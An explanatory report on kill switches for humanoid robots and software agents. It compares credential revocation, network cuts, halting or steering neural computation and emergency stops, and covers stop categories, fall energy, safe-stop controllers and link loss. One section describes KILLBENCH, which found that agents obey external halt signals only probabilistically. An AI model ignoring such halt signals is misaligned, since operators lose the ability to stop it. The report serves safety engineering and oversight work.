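# Kill switches for robots and autonomous agents: cutting network access compared with disabling internal processing

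## What does it mean to switch off a machine that acts on its own?

A kill switch is any mechanism that lets a person or another system stop an autonomous system from continuing what it is doing. The idea comes from industry. Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, trace it to emergency-stop buttons, dead-man's controls and the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor, and they note that in all of these the ability to halt the process lies outside it. Stopping a lathe takes little more than cutting the current and letting the spindle run down. A robot that balances on two legs and uses a neural network to make decisions has several parts that an operator could switch off, and the choice of part determines what condition the robot ends up in.

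The American company Agility Robotics builds a humanoid robot, Digit, for work such as carrying boxes across a warehouse. The company's *Digit By the Numbers* gives the robot's standing height as 5 feet 9 inches and its carrying capacity as 35 pounds (about 16 kg). Suppose Digit is in mid-stride with a full box when its operator sees a colleague step into its path. The operator could withdraw the robot's permission to work, cut its wireless link, kill the program that chooses its actions, or cut power to its motors. Each of these is a kill switch in the sense above, but they act on different layers of the machine.

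### From goal to motor

Robots of this kind run on a stack of controllers, with slower ones at the top setting targets for faster ones below. *Helix*, from Figure, another maker of humanoids, describes a design with two networks. The top one is a model with 7 billion parameters that interprets camera images and a spoken or written instruction, and updates its representation of the goal 7 to 9 times a second. The second, with 80 million parameters, uses that representation and the newest images to set target positions for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a newer version that extends the second network to the whole body and adds a third below it, which keeps the robot balanced and sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second.

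The fast network uses whatever goal the top layer last left in shared memory, without waiting for a new one. In the original Helix, it issues between 22 and 29 sets of targets per goal update. Both networks run on the robot's own computers. In other designs, the top layer runs on a remote server, which the robot reaches through an API (application programming interface), a channel that lets one program request a service from another.

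At the bottom are the motor drives, which turn a target position into a twisting force, or torque, at each joint. *HiLo* (2025), a paper on humanoid walking, gives the rule for the GR1, a 55 kg robot from the company Fourier that takes torque commands 1,000 times a second:

τ = K_p (q_target − q) − K_d q̇

Here q is the joint's measured angle, q̇ is its speed, and K_p and K_d are fixed gains. The joint behaves like a damped spring that pulls toward the target angle. The rule has no term for the age of the target, so if the layers above stop sending new targets and nothing else intervenes, the joint keeps pulling toward the last angle it received. For a robot in mid-stride, that angle is part of a pose it was only meant to pass through.

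Control rates differ a good deal between machines. For the Unitree G1, a lightweight humanoid with 29 powered joints, *SENTINEL* (2025) reports a control policy that updates 50 times a second and a lower-level joint controller that updates 200 times a second.

| Layer | What it does | Published rates |
|---|---|---|
| Planning model, remote or onboard | Sets the goal from images and language | 7–9 per second (Figure, Helix) |
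| Action policy | Turns the goal into joint targets | 200 per second (Figure, Helix 02); 50 per second (G1, *SENTINEL*) |
| Balance and motion controller | Keeps the body upright while it tracks the targets | 1,000 per second (Figure, Helix 02) |
| Motor drives | Turn targets into torque | 200 per second (G1, *SENTINEL*); 1,000 per second (GR1, *HiLo*) |

A safety controller runs alongside this stack. It is a separate, much simpler computer that can stop the motors whatever the main software does. In *Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics describes adding one to Digit so that it could intervene if the main control system had a bug or made a bad decision.

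### Four places to cut

The documentation for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, distinguishes between the possible ways to stop the robot. According to *Robot Services*, a program must first authenticate itself, then acquire a lease that puts it in control, keep meeting the conditions of a software stop, and switch on motor power before it can send commands to move the robot. An operator can interrupt that sequence at any step.

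Of the possible cuts, revoking permission acts furthest from the robot's body. A credential is a key, token or certificate that proves that a machine or program may use a service or issue commands, and revoking it makes it invalid before its normal expiry. This has no immediate effect on the robot's legs. The program is refused the next time it presents the credential, but the commands it has already sent remain in place. For this reason, Boston Dynamics advises programmers to send short-lived commands and keep renewing them, so that Spot stops if the program fails. Spot's interface for direct control of the joints requires an expiry time, to prevent "runaway commands", according to Boston Dynamics' *Joint Control API (Beta)*. The same interface lets the robot extrapolate a joint's movement from its last commanded speed, so a limb that is working correctly may keep moving for a moment after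 the final message.

Cutting communication separates the robot from everything located elsewhere, which may include a remote planning model, the warehouse's fleet software and the operator's tablet, but the onboard computers keep running. A robot with its planner in a data centre would lose the top layer of its stack, while one built like the original Helix would keep everything from camera input to joint targets. The link may also carry safety functions. An earlier version of Agility Robotics' Digit relied on a safety controller outside the robot, and the robot would fall when communication failed. The company has since moved the safety controller on board and added a controlled stop for when the link is lost, although it still runs every deployed Digit behind physical barriers.

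A public incident offers similar but less certain evidence. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) reports that a humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 toppled onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs while engineers tried to restrain it. Its remote link had reportedly failed just before. NDTV relies on a video from social media and gives no technical cause, so the lost link may or may not have set off the thrashing. If the link was down, though, losing it did not stop the robot from moving.

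Stopping the computation means halting the programs that produce the actions, and the result depends on which program the operator halts. If the planning model stops in a robot like Figure's, the fast neural network would keep working from the last stored goal, unless the designers had added a check on the goal's age. If the balance controller stops, the robot's joints still have torque, but nothing coordinates it.

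All of these cuts remove a source of new commands. Only cutting motor power acts directly on the motion, and it works without the software's cooperation. A column in Mint about companion robots in the home calls for a hardware switch of this kind, one that does not depend on Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot's compliance. But a legged robot needs motor power to stay standing. Boston Dynamics warns that an abrupt cut makes Spot drop. Rainbow Robotics' *emergency stop procedures*, in the manual for its walking robot RBQ, warn that the legs do not lock when the power goes, so the robot may still slide, roll or fall on a slope, on stairs or on a slippery floor. Digit's emergency stop therefore keeps the actuators powered until the robot has come to rest without toppling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Safety engineers classify this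 as a category 1 stop.

The operator therefore wants a safe state, meaning a condition of the machine in which the risk to people is acceptably low. Which condition is safe depends on the machine and the situation. A wheeled cart on a level floor is usually safe standing still without power. When Digit is holding a box near a person, a safe state more likely means standing still with the motors on, or crouching before they switch off.

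Designers can link the cuts with a watchdog, a timer that triggers a fallback when an expected signal fails to arrive. Spot has a configurable watchdog. In the example in Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, a robot that receives no signal from its controlling program logs the event after 10 seconds, starts an automatic return after 15, shuts off motor power after 25 and turns itself off after 60. Spot's software stop works on the same principle. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* requires each check-in to answer a new numerical challenge, so a frozen program can't pass by repeating an old message. With a watchdog, cutting the network does eventually affect the motors, but somebody chose the delay and the response in advance, perhaps without the current situation in mind.

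### Two meanings of "activation-level"

The cut in computation has the least settled terminology of the four. "Activation-level shutdown" can refer to either of two operations on a neural network, which have little in common except where in the network they act.

One way to switch off such a machine is to halt its neural network's computation altogether. The operator ends the process, powers down the computer, or denies the chip permission to run. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 proposal of the last kind from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that would work only with a valid authorisation. Axios also points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not stop them. A robot with all its neural networks on board is easier to shut down in this respect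 because its computers are in one place and a person can physically reach them.

The other operation leaves the neural network running and changes what it computes. Activations are the intermediate numbers a neural network calculates between its input and its output, and researchers have learned to overwrite some of them while a robot is working. The method in *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) looks for individual neurons whose contribution corresponds to a concept such as "up" or "slow" and activates them. This changed the height or speed of a robot arm's movements without retraining. *RoboIRS* (2026) trains a simple classifier to tell the activations of successful attempts from those of failed ones, then pushes the activations toward success when the robot meets an unfamiliar task. The phrase "activation-level steering" appears in this literature,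 for instance in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026).

The methods in these papers are meant to make robots do their tasks differently or better, not to stop them, and steering a robot is further from shutting it down than the shared vocabulary suggests. Babu and colleagues compared a fixed intervention, which replaces the chosen activations with a constant, with one that a feedback controller adjusts as the robot moves. In simulated tasks, the feedback version kept the success rate near the unsteered level of about 71%, while strong fixed interventions drove it as low as 1.8%. That low rate does not show that the robot stopped, because a robot can fail at its task while moving vigorously. In one example, the fixed intervention was supposed to raise the robot's arm as it put a mug into a microwave, but it raised the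 arm so far that the arm hit the top of the oven.

This is because a network with altered activations still produces an output at every step, and the lower layers of the control stack still carry it out. Forcing the output to zero would not reliably help. Where the output sets joint positions, as with the G1 in *SENTINEL*, zero corresponds to some posture, and the drives will move the limbs toward it. Halting the computation at least stops new targets from being produced, while altering it produces different targets that someone would have to show are safe.

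### Inside the agent or around it

Lee and colleagues instead distinguish internal from external kill switches in their paper introducing KILLBENCH, a test of whether outside signals can stop an AI agent that is doing harm on the web. They define an internal kill switch as one that modifies the agent's weights (the numbers fixed in training), its standing instructions, or the software that runs the model, which requires privileged access. An external kill switch acts only through the agent's environment, for example through text on a web page that the agent reads, so anyone who controls what the agent takes in can deploy it.

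An external signal can fail because the agent never receives it, or because the agent receives it and carries on. KILLBENCH guarantees delivery and measures only compliance, so it describes its figures as an upper bound on what such a signal would achieve in practice. Even with guaranteed delivery, it found that halting was probabilistic and that the probability varied strongly with the underlying model.

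Both forms of activation-level shutdown are internal on this definition. Network and credential cuts are harder to classify. Lee and colleagues list network-level protocols and gating at the model's server as other families of external switch, but the second needs the cooperation of whoever runs the server, and neither relies on the agent reading and obeying an instruction. They also argue that any practical mechanism has to work through external inputs, because a malicious AI is a black box to its defender. This argument is persuasive for a stranger's agent on the web but applies poorly to the warehouse, where the operator owns the robot, can usually reach its network and computers, and can fit a switch to its motor power supply that works without the model's compliance.

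### When there is no body

An agent that exists only as software is simpler to stop than a robot in one way, because its process can stop in the middle of a step without a machine falling on someone. The halted program itself is often already in a safe state, but actions it started in other systems may continue. An opinion piece in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, and the business has to find out whether the money is pending, gone or still recoverable.

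Saved instructions, shared memory and changed settings can outlast an AI agent and influence other programs, and stopping the agent may even trigger further activity. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore proposes a shutdown controller for tests of AI agents. The controller keeps records of what each agent has started, stores them where the agents cannot reach them, and uses them to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. If the records are incomplete, it may have to interrupt unrelated work as well. It cannot stop activity that has already passed beyond the evaluator's control.

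Commercial and official approaches to stopping software agents rely more on controlling credentials and networks than on the agent's own process. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Gulf News reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and break the link between an agent and the infrastructure running its model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that the agency wants the agent's execution, its supporting infrastructure and its model service kept separate where possible, with connections denied by default.

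This advice is sensible for a program, which isn't harmed by losing its connections. In a walking robot, the same approach affects only the upper layers of the stack, while the lower layers depend on whatever fallback their designers provided. As with a software agent, stopping the robot may also fail to stop processes it has already started. If Digit has signalled a conveyor to start, the conveyor keeps running after Digit stops.

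## How does an emergency stop work, and when is cutting power dangerous?

Factories have long cut motor power, usually with an emergency stop, a manually triggered safety function that overrides normal control and stops hazardous motion. Pressing a red button triggers the equipment that stops the machine, and that equipment has to work even when one of its own parts has already failed.

### From the button to the brakes

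A typical emergency-stop button has two contacts, each in its own circuit carrying a small current. Pressing the button opens both circuits, and the safety controller stops the machine when it detects the loss of current. A severed cable has the same effect. The second circuit is there in case one contact sticks shut. The controller continuously compares the two channels, and if only one opens, it stops the machine and blocks a restart until someone has repaired the fault. *Safe collaboration with ABB robots* (Behnisch, 2008), a white paper from the robot maker, describes dual channels as the normal way to achieve the redundancy that industrial robots need.

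The controller then has to remove torque from the motors. One way is to open two contactors, heavy electrical switches wired in series in the supply line. If one has welded shut, the other still breaks the circuit. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a feasibility study from Siemens, uses as its reference a chain that runs from the button through a fail-safe input module and a fail-safe PLC (programmable logic controller, an industrial computer) to two contactors.

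In many newer machines, the controller instead sends the stop signal to the motor drives, which have built-in stop functions. Robot arms often have brakes too. An electric current holds each brake open against a spring, so when the power is cut, the spring closes the brake and the arm locks.

Releasing the emergency stop button does not restart the machine. In the robot cell that Ding and colleagues built, an operator must release the button and then acknowledge the stop on a control panel before anything moves.

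### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by whether and when the motors lose power. In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power at once, and the machine coasts or its brakes engage. Schneider Electric describes this as an uncontrolled stop. In a category 1 stop, the motors use their power to slow the machine and lose it once the machine is at rest. In a category 2 stop, the motors still have power after the machine stops, according to JVL's *Integrated Servo Motors MAC050*, a motor manual that reproduces parts of the standard's European edition.

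An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1. According to JVL, the choice depends on a risk assessment of the machine, and the stop must override all other functions in every operating mode. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* confirms that category 2 does not qualify, presumably because it leaves the motors able to move. JVL also notes that opening the main supply switch produces a category 0 stop. Disconnecting a robot's battery would have the same effect, even if the manufacturer had programmed a gentler stop.

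Control Design gives an example for each permitted type of emergency stop. A fire calls for category 0, because people need to get out and the machine's condition no longer matters much. Category 1 is better for a cold-rolling mill, which holds sheet metal under high tension, because the drives can release the tension gradually. An abrupt loss of power would leave the sheet taut and liable to break.

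Motor drives carry out these stops through standard functions. Safe Torque Off (STO) stops the drive from supplying the current that produces torque, but the drive's electronics may stay on. Safe Stop 1 (SS1) brakes the motor first and then applies STO. Safe Stop 2 (SS2) brakes the motor and then holds it in position under power while the drive monitors it for movement. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* equates STO with category 0 and SS1 with category 1. On the robots that Epson's *Emergency Stop* covers, pressing the button runs SS1 and then STO.

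| Stop category | Power to the motors | Drive function | Permitted as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | Safe Torque Off | Yes |
| 1 | On during braking, then off | Safe Stop 1 | Yes |
| 2 | On during braking and afterwards | Safe Stop 2 | No |

### Reading the figures in a manual

Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function*, from the manual for its robot arms, describes an emergency stop that uses STO or SS1, with SS1 as the default. The manual lists 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for this stop and rates it "PL e Cat. 4".

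A dangerous failure is one that would prevent the emergency stop from working when someone needed it. Faults that halt the robot unnecessarily don't count. At the stated rate, a dangerous failure would occur on average once in about 35 million hours, or roughly 4,000 years of continuous running. No robot lasts that long, so the rate is easier to understand for a fleet. A thousand such arms running day and night would have about one dangerous failure every four years, and it would hurt someone only if a person needed the stop before anyone had found the fault.

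PL stands for performance level, a scale from a to e in the machine safety standard ISO 13849-1. Level e is the highest and requires a rate of dangerous failures below 10⁻⁷ per hour, while level d allows up to 10⁻⁶. As Ding and colleagues explain, the level also depends on the circuit's redundancy, the share of dangerous faults that the system detects, and its resistance to a single cause that disables both channels. "Cat. 4" refers to the redundancy, which is graded B, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and is unrelated to the stop categories above.

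Doosan's manual lists a second function, the protective stop, which is triggered automatically by a sensor such as a pressure mat or a light curtain (a row of beams that a person interrupts by walking through). This stop has a higher failure rate than the emergency stop, 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and a lower performance level, PL d. It may also use SS2, since it isn't an emergency stop. Although the emergency stop has the better rating, Doosan Robotics tells users to treat it as a complementary measure and not as a safeguard. It works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the red button in time, and the failure rate doesn't include the chance that they won't.

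It also leaves out whether stopping was a good idea. Prather and Keller (2025) argue in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* that failures per hour are a poor measure of how dangerous a balancing robot is, because the robot can fall with every component working if the push is too hard or the floor too uneven. They would rather measure how often it stays upright under stated conditions.

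### Stopping distance

Even a perfect emergency stop takes time and space. If a machine brakes at a constant rate, it travels this far after the signal:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

A robot travels a distance of vt + v²/(2a) after receiving a stop signal, where v is its speed, t is the delay before braking begins and a is the deceleration. For example, a robot that moves at 1 m/s, starts to brake after 0.1 seconds and slows at 2 m/s² covers 0.10 m before braking and 0.25 m during it, a total of 0.35 m in 0.6 seconds. A person walking toward it at 1.5 m/s covers another 0.9 m in that time, so the two need to be at least 1.25 m apart when the signal arrives.

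The distance covered before braking rises in proportion to the speed, while the braking distance rises with its square, so doubling the speed to 2 m/s raises the total to 1.2 m. At the original speed, a half-second delay would raise the total to 0.75 m, most of which the robot would cover before it began to slow.

The formula also shows why cutting power can lengthen a stop. If a cart has no mechanical brakes, only friction slows it after a category 0 stop, perhaps at 0.5 m/s², and it rolls 1.1 m. In a category 1 stop, its motors can brake it, and it stops in 0.35 m.

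A humanoid slows down by pushing against the floor with its feet, and it may need another step before it can stand still. If it topples, its head and arms land well beyond its feet, so people may need to stay farther away than its stopping distance. As an illustration, not a proposed rule, Prather and Keller sketch a protective zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, extended to allow for its current velocity. The average humanoid in the database they use is 163 cm tall, so the zone would reach more than four times as far as the 0.35 m in the example.

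### Machines that need power to be safe

Aaron Prather, a director at the standards organisation ASTM International, led the humanoid study group at the engineers' association IEEE that produced the *Pathway Study*. He told MIT Technology Review that when a worker presses the red button on a traditional robot, the power goes and the robot stops. In his account, a humanoid has to keep pushing through its legs to balance, so cutting the power will probably make it fall, and the fall may be more dangerous than whatever made the worker press the button. According to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, Melonee Wise, speaking as chief product officer of Agility Robotics, complained at a trade conference that humanoids across the industry lacked even a basic red stop button.

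The energy in such a fall is easy to estimate. A 70 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.8 m releases

E = m·g·h = 70 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 550 joules.

Digit's full 16 kg box would have to fall 3.5 m to release as much energy. If a robot fell on someone, the floor and the robot's structure would absorb some of the energy, but almost all current humanoids have hard shells of metal, carbon fibre or plastic. Prather and Keller warn that a collapsing robot weighing 60 kg or more could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person.

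Brakes on the joints do not solve this. An industrial arm bolted to the floor is normally safe with its joints locked and its power off, but a humanoid locks in whatever pose it was in, possibly on one foot. Prather and Keller advise engineers to assume that any locked pose is unstable.

A gripper that holds its load by motor torque, air pressure or suction may also let go when the supply fails, and a 16 kg box that falls one metre lands with about 160 joules of energy. Prather and Keller cite existing guidance, which recommends that grippers should not drop their load when they lose power. A spring or a self-locking mechanism can keep the gripper shut, but it would also keep a hand trapped inside. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical manual from the American workplace safety agency, gives the example of a hydraulic arm that drops onto a worker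 when a line bursts and the pressure falls. According to the manual, electric robots are safer and faster to stop or power down than hydraulic or pneumatic ones.

A multirotor drone has no lift without its motors. If someone cuts them at a height of 30 m, the drone hits the ground about 2.5 seconds later at nearly 90 km/h, ignoring air resistance. Landing or hovering is usually better. Cutting the motors makes sense after touchdown, or when letting the drone fly on would be worse than crashing it where it is.

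Stopping a surgical robot can be dangerous while its instrument is inside the patient. If the arm goes limp, its weight may drag on the tissue. If brakes lock the arm, the patient's breathing may move tissue against the fixed instrument. It may be safer to keep the motors on at low force until the surgeon can withdraw the instrument, but a general-purpose stop button would not do this.

### Where the certified chain ends

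Machine safety standards treat the unpowered state as the safe one, but a walking robot's safe state is standing balanced with its motors on and its control software still working. Ding and colleagues call this problem with humanoids the fail-passive gap. To locate the gap, they built a conventional safety system around a Unitree G1 that picked up and put down small cubes in a space of 3 by 1.5 m. A light curtain guarded the open side. A fail-safe PLC monitored the curtain and an emergency-stop button, and sent its stop command to the robot by radio. The command was for the robot's own walking software to bring it to a balanced stand, and there were no contactors to cut its power.

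Established methods can give a failure rate for everything up to where the command leaves the PLC. In the Siemens reference example, the emergency-stop device and its monitoring contribute about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour, and the control electronics contribute 5 × 10⁻⁹. In the ordinary machine, the chain ends with two contactors, whose failure rate is also known. In the humanoid cell, the command goes to a standard Linux computer without a safety rating and then to balancing software whose failure rate nobody has established. Ding and colleagues therefore do not claim that the complete stop meets any performance level.

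The same caution applies to commercial ratings. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit's safety PLC provides functions at PL d. That rating describes the safety electronics, not how often the robot stays on its feet.

Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their balanced stand to a category 1 stop, but they leave the final classification open because they have not verified whether and when the robot cuts power to its own motors. If the robot keeps standing with its motors running, the stop fits category 2, which cannot serve as an emergency stop. To complete a category 1 stop, the robot has to reach a posture it can hold without power.

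A humanoid that stops by balancing in place relies on part of its control software to carry out the stop, so this method is least reliable as a kill switch when that software is the reason somebody pressed the button. An arm with contactors that cut power to its motors stops regardless of what its software is doing.

### Kneeling before the power goes

One solution is to give the robot a limited time to get down before cutting its power. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, told MIT Technology Review that the latest Digit has a set period to try to reach a safe state. It might let go of whatever it is carrying and get down on all fours before it shuts off. To do this, the robot has to get its feet under it, lose its forward speed, lower its body and make contact with the floor before the motors lose power. If its centre of mass then has only 0.2 m left to drop, a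 70 kg machine releases about 140 joules as it falls, a quarter of the energy of a fall from standing.

The time limit matters because a stop that waited for the software to report success might never finish. When the time runs out, a safety controller can cut the power anyway. The robot may then fall as it would have after an immediate cut, but people nearby will also have been exposed to whatever it did in the meantime. A person walking at 1.5 m/s can cover 3 m during a two-second descent.

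The descent itself can hurt someone. A box that Digit releases may land on a bystander, and a robot that throws out an arm to steady itself may hit one. Prather and Keller point out that most safety standards require that a stop not introduce new hazards, but a humanoid may be unable to reach a stable position without some risky movement. They suggest that when a person comes close, the robot should adopt a nearly motionless stance from which it would fall away from that person if it lost power. An ISO working group has begun drafting a safety standard for robots that balance actively.

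### Deciding whether to stop or fall

Sometimes a robot is moving too fast or leaning too far to stop without falling. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes the set of states from which a robot's fallback controller can reliably bring it to a stable end position. A learned monitor estimates whether the robot is still in that set and triggers the stop before the robot leaves it. Unlike with a usual emergency stop button, the robot may stop while nothing is visibly wrong, because a later stop would fail.

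Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, address how a robot should choose between standing and damping when the stop command arrives. They trained a controller solely to bring the G1 to a stable stand from whatever it was doing. They also trained two neural networks to predict whether the controller would succeed. One estimates the probability of success from the results of earlier attempts. The other produces a danger score and was trained on physical signs such as the height and tilt of the body and whether the robot has come to rest. The robot attempts the stop only if both networks have rated it feasible at each of the last few control steps. Otherwise, it switches to damping.

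Damping uses the joint rule given earlier with the gain K_p set near zero, so the joint no longer pulls toward a target angle but still resists movement. The robot sinks slowly, which is softer than a collapse without power, but it doesn't control how it lands.

In simulation, the stopping controller succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 trials, which started from poses and speeds taken from recordings of human movement. Success stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s, and the controller could recover up to a limit of around 2 to 3 m/s. It was much less reliable in the most dangerous situations. Long and colleagues triggered the stop near the most dangerous moment of 59 recorded movements, ten times for each. The controller failed in only 9 of the 510 trials with danger scores of 0.6 or less, but in all 30 with scores above 1.0. A test on a physical robot covered only five movements.

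The decision rule approved 3.89% of the stops that would fail, and 99.78% of the stops it approved succeeded. If both figures describe the same 179,650 trials, they imply that the rule approved about 113,000 stops and that around a third of the robots that could have stopped upright would have fallen instead. That may be the right tradeoff for a robot alone in its cell, where a failed stop could be worse than a gentle fall, but an unnecessary fall is also a serious mistake when a person is beside the robot.

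### Learning to fall

A robot that is going to fall can try to land in a way that limits the damage. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a G1 a small network that monitors for falls and a second one that takes over the body when a fall has become unavoidable. They trained the second by trial and error in simulation, penalizing heavy impacts and overloaded joints. They penalized blows to the head or hands, which hold expensive sensors and mechanisms, 2,000 times as heavily as blows to the torso or thighs. The robot learned to pull in its legs and lower its pelvis so that its lower body landed first, to brace itself with its elbows, and to flip its hands up out of the way. In some falls it twisted its waist by 180 degrees, which no human could do.

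Across more than 5,000 simulated falls, the average peak contact force was 1,279 newtons, compared with 4,036 for a robot that keeps trying to walk as it falls, a reduction of 68.3%. Compared with damping, which is a fairer baseline, the force fell by 59%. On the physical robot, Meng and colleagues measured the peak impulse, the force of the impact added up over a tenth of a second. It was 286 newton-seconds, against 367 with damping. This 22% improvement is still worthwhile, but it is much smaller than the 68.3% reduction in simulation.

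The warning network gave about 0.4 seconds' notice before impact and misclassified 0.06% of stable states as falls. Because it runs 50 times a second, that rate would produce a false alarm about every half a minute if the errors were independent and the test states typical. The test data deliberately included disturbances, so ordinary walking should cause fewer false alarms, and the network raised none when the researchers gave the real robot pushes from which it could recover. A robot working full shifts would still need longer trials.

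*SafeFall* is reliable only on flat or nearly flat ground, which excludes stairs and ledges, where the worst falls happen. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) adds a depth camera so the robot can adapt its fall and recovery to the terrain. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one controller to prevent falls, soften them and get the robot up again. When a real G1 suddenly lost its balance, the controller made it fall sideways and cushion the fall with an arm.

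Much of this research aims to protect the robot. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the commercial reason that a robot with one broken part has to stop working and wait for repair, whereas a person can sacrifice an arm or a leg to save the head. The penalties in *SafeFall* likewise contain no term for a person nearby. A robot that swings its torso to save its camera could hit someone it would have missed by simply collapsing. To protect bystanders, a falling controller would need to detect where they are, and its designers would have to penalize injuring a person far more than breaking the robot's hand.

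These controllers also need working motors throughout the fall, and a category 0 stop cuts the motors' power at the start. After that, only the robot's build can soften the impact. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) tested soft protectors on a humanoid, including when someone pushed it over while it was dancing. It also trained the robot to land on its padded areas, which requires working motors, but the padding still cushions a fall when the power is off.

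## What does a robot do when its network link or model API is cut?

Unlike an emergency stop, cutting a robot's network link sends no signal to the motors. The robot carries on until one of its own programs detects that messages have stopped arriving and responds. Whether that happens, and how long it takes, depends on where the model that chooses the robot's actions is running and on what the designers programmed the robot to do without that model.

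### When a server sends the actions

Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops general-purpose models for robots, publishes code for running them under the name openpi. The model can run on a server, with only a small client program on the robot's side. The client shrinks the camera images to 224 by 224 pixels and sends them to the server with the state of the robot's joints and a written instruction. The server returns an action chunk, which is a short sequence of motor commands. The client can carry out several steps of the chunk "open-loop", meaning without correcting them from new images, before it requests another.

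The server may be in the same room as the robot or in a commercial data centre. In the openpi instructions for DROID, a robot-arm platform, the laptop that controls the arm lacks a powerful graphics processor, so it queries a second machine that has one. Modal (2026), a cloud company, reports that its own service adds 10 to 15 milliseconds of network delay for Physical Intelligence's robots. A robot moving at 1 m/s covers 1 to 1.5 cm in that time, so distance from the server matters little while the link is good.

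An imperfect link matters more, because a robot in a continuous control loop may start to move badly while its connection is still nominally up. Modal explains that its usual type of connection was a poor fit because one late packet can hold up everything behind it, and even small stalls can degrade such a robot's behaviour. The two companies built a different channel that stays open and avoids those stalls.

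If the link fails completely just after a chunk of commands arrives, the robot still has that whole chunk left to run. SGLang, a program for serving AI models, appears to list a chunk length of 50 steps for Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model, which would last one second at 50 steps a second. That is probably at the long end, since Modal describes the output as commands for "the next fraction of a second".

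How much of the chunk the robot executes depends on whether its client program keeps sending commands while it waits for a new chunk. The sample program in openpi sends nothing to the robot until the reply arrives. If it requests a new chunk after 25 steps, the robot stops receiving commands half a second after the last chunk came in. Another program might keep executing the old chunk while it waits, so the robot would receive commands for the full second. Either way, the remaining commands are based on images from before the link failed, so they don't account for anyone who has since stepped in front of the robot.

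When the commands run out, an arm that takes joint positions will usually hold the last one. A wheeled base that takes speeds may keep rolling at the last one unless its controller has a timeout. Someone therefore has to write a fallback, and the openpi guide to remote use does not include one.

When the link or API is cut, software typically raises an error first. BEHAVIOR's *network_utils*, part of a robot simulator that adapts the openpi client, raises one kind of error when it cannot restore the connection and another when a reply takes too long. That is enough in a simulation, where the worst outcome is a spoiled trial. On a physical robot, the error doesn't stop the motors by itself. Unless someone has written code that catches the error and commands a stop, the program may end and leave the motors with their last command.

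A watchdog is meant to handle this case, but its effect depends on which signal it monitors. The robot in the earlier stopping example moved at 1 m/s and slowed at 2 m/s², so it took half a second and 0.25 m to stop. The table adds the delay before braking starts and gives the gap needed to keep the robot from reaching a person walking toward it at 1.5 m/s.

| What happens after the link fails | Delay before braking | Robot travels | Gap needed |
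|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.5 s watchdog on the server's messages trips and interrupts the chunk | 0.5 s | 0.75 m | 2.25 m |
| A 1 s chunk plays out, then the robot brakes | 1.0 s | 1.25 m | 3.5 m |
| A 1 s chunk plays out, then a 0.5 s watchdog on the joint commands trips | 1.5 s | 1.75 m | 4.75 m |

These distances assume that the robot moves at full speed for the whole chunk. In many chunks it would not, for instance when it was already slowing to pick something up.

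A designer could easily end up with the 1.75 m stop by accident. A watchdog in the motor controller checks that joint commands keep arriving. After the cut, the client keeps supplying them from the stored chunk, so this watchdog detects no fault until the chunk ends. A watchdog on the server's messages starts counting at the cut, but it shortens the stop only if it can interrupt the chunk. Interrupting the chunk is fine for a cart, but a humanoid with one foot in the air needs a controller that can bring it to a stand from that pose, and the previous section showed how often that can fail at speed.

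### When only the planner is remote

Google's current robot models can divide the work differently. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced three of them on 30 July 2026. Gemini Robotics 2 turns images and language into motor commands and can control a whole humanoid. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a reasoning model that observes the room, plans the steps of a task, sends them to the model that moves the robot, and tracks progress until the task is done. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 also produces motor commands but is small enough to run on the robot itself.

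Google offers ER 2 to developers over the internet through AI Studio, so a developer could pair it with On-Device 2 on a two-armed robot. Parada doesn't discuss what the robot would do if the link failed, but the likely result is fairly clear from how the two models divide the work.

Suppose the planner has just sent the instruction to put a kettle on a shelf, and the link drops as the gripper closes on the handle. The onboard model still has the instruction, the camera images and control of the arms, so the robot will probably put the kettle on the shelf. It can also react if the kettle slips, which a robot playing out a stored chunk of actions cannot do. Once the kettle is on the shelf, the robot has no new instruction and can't reach the model that recognises when a step is finished. It might hold still, or it might keep reaching for the kettle. Its developers would have to test this,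 because if the onboard model was trained on successful attempts, its training data may include few examples of having nothing left to do.

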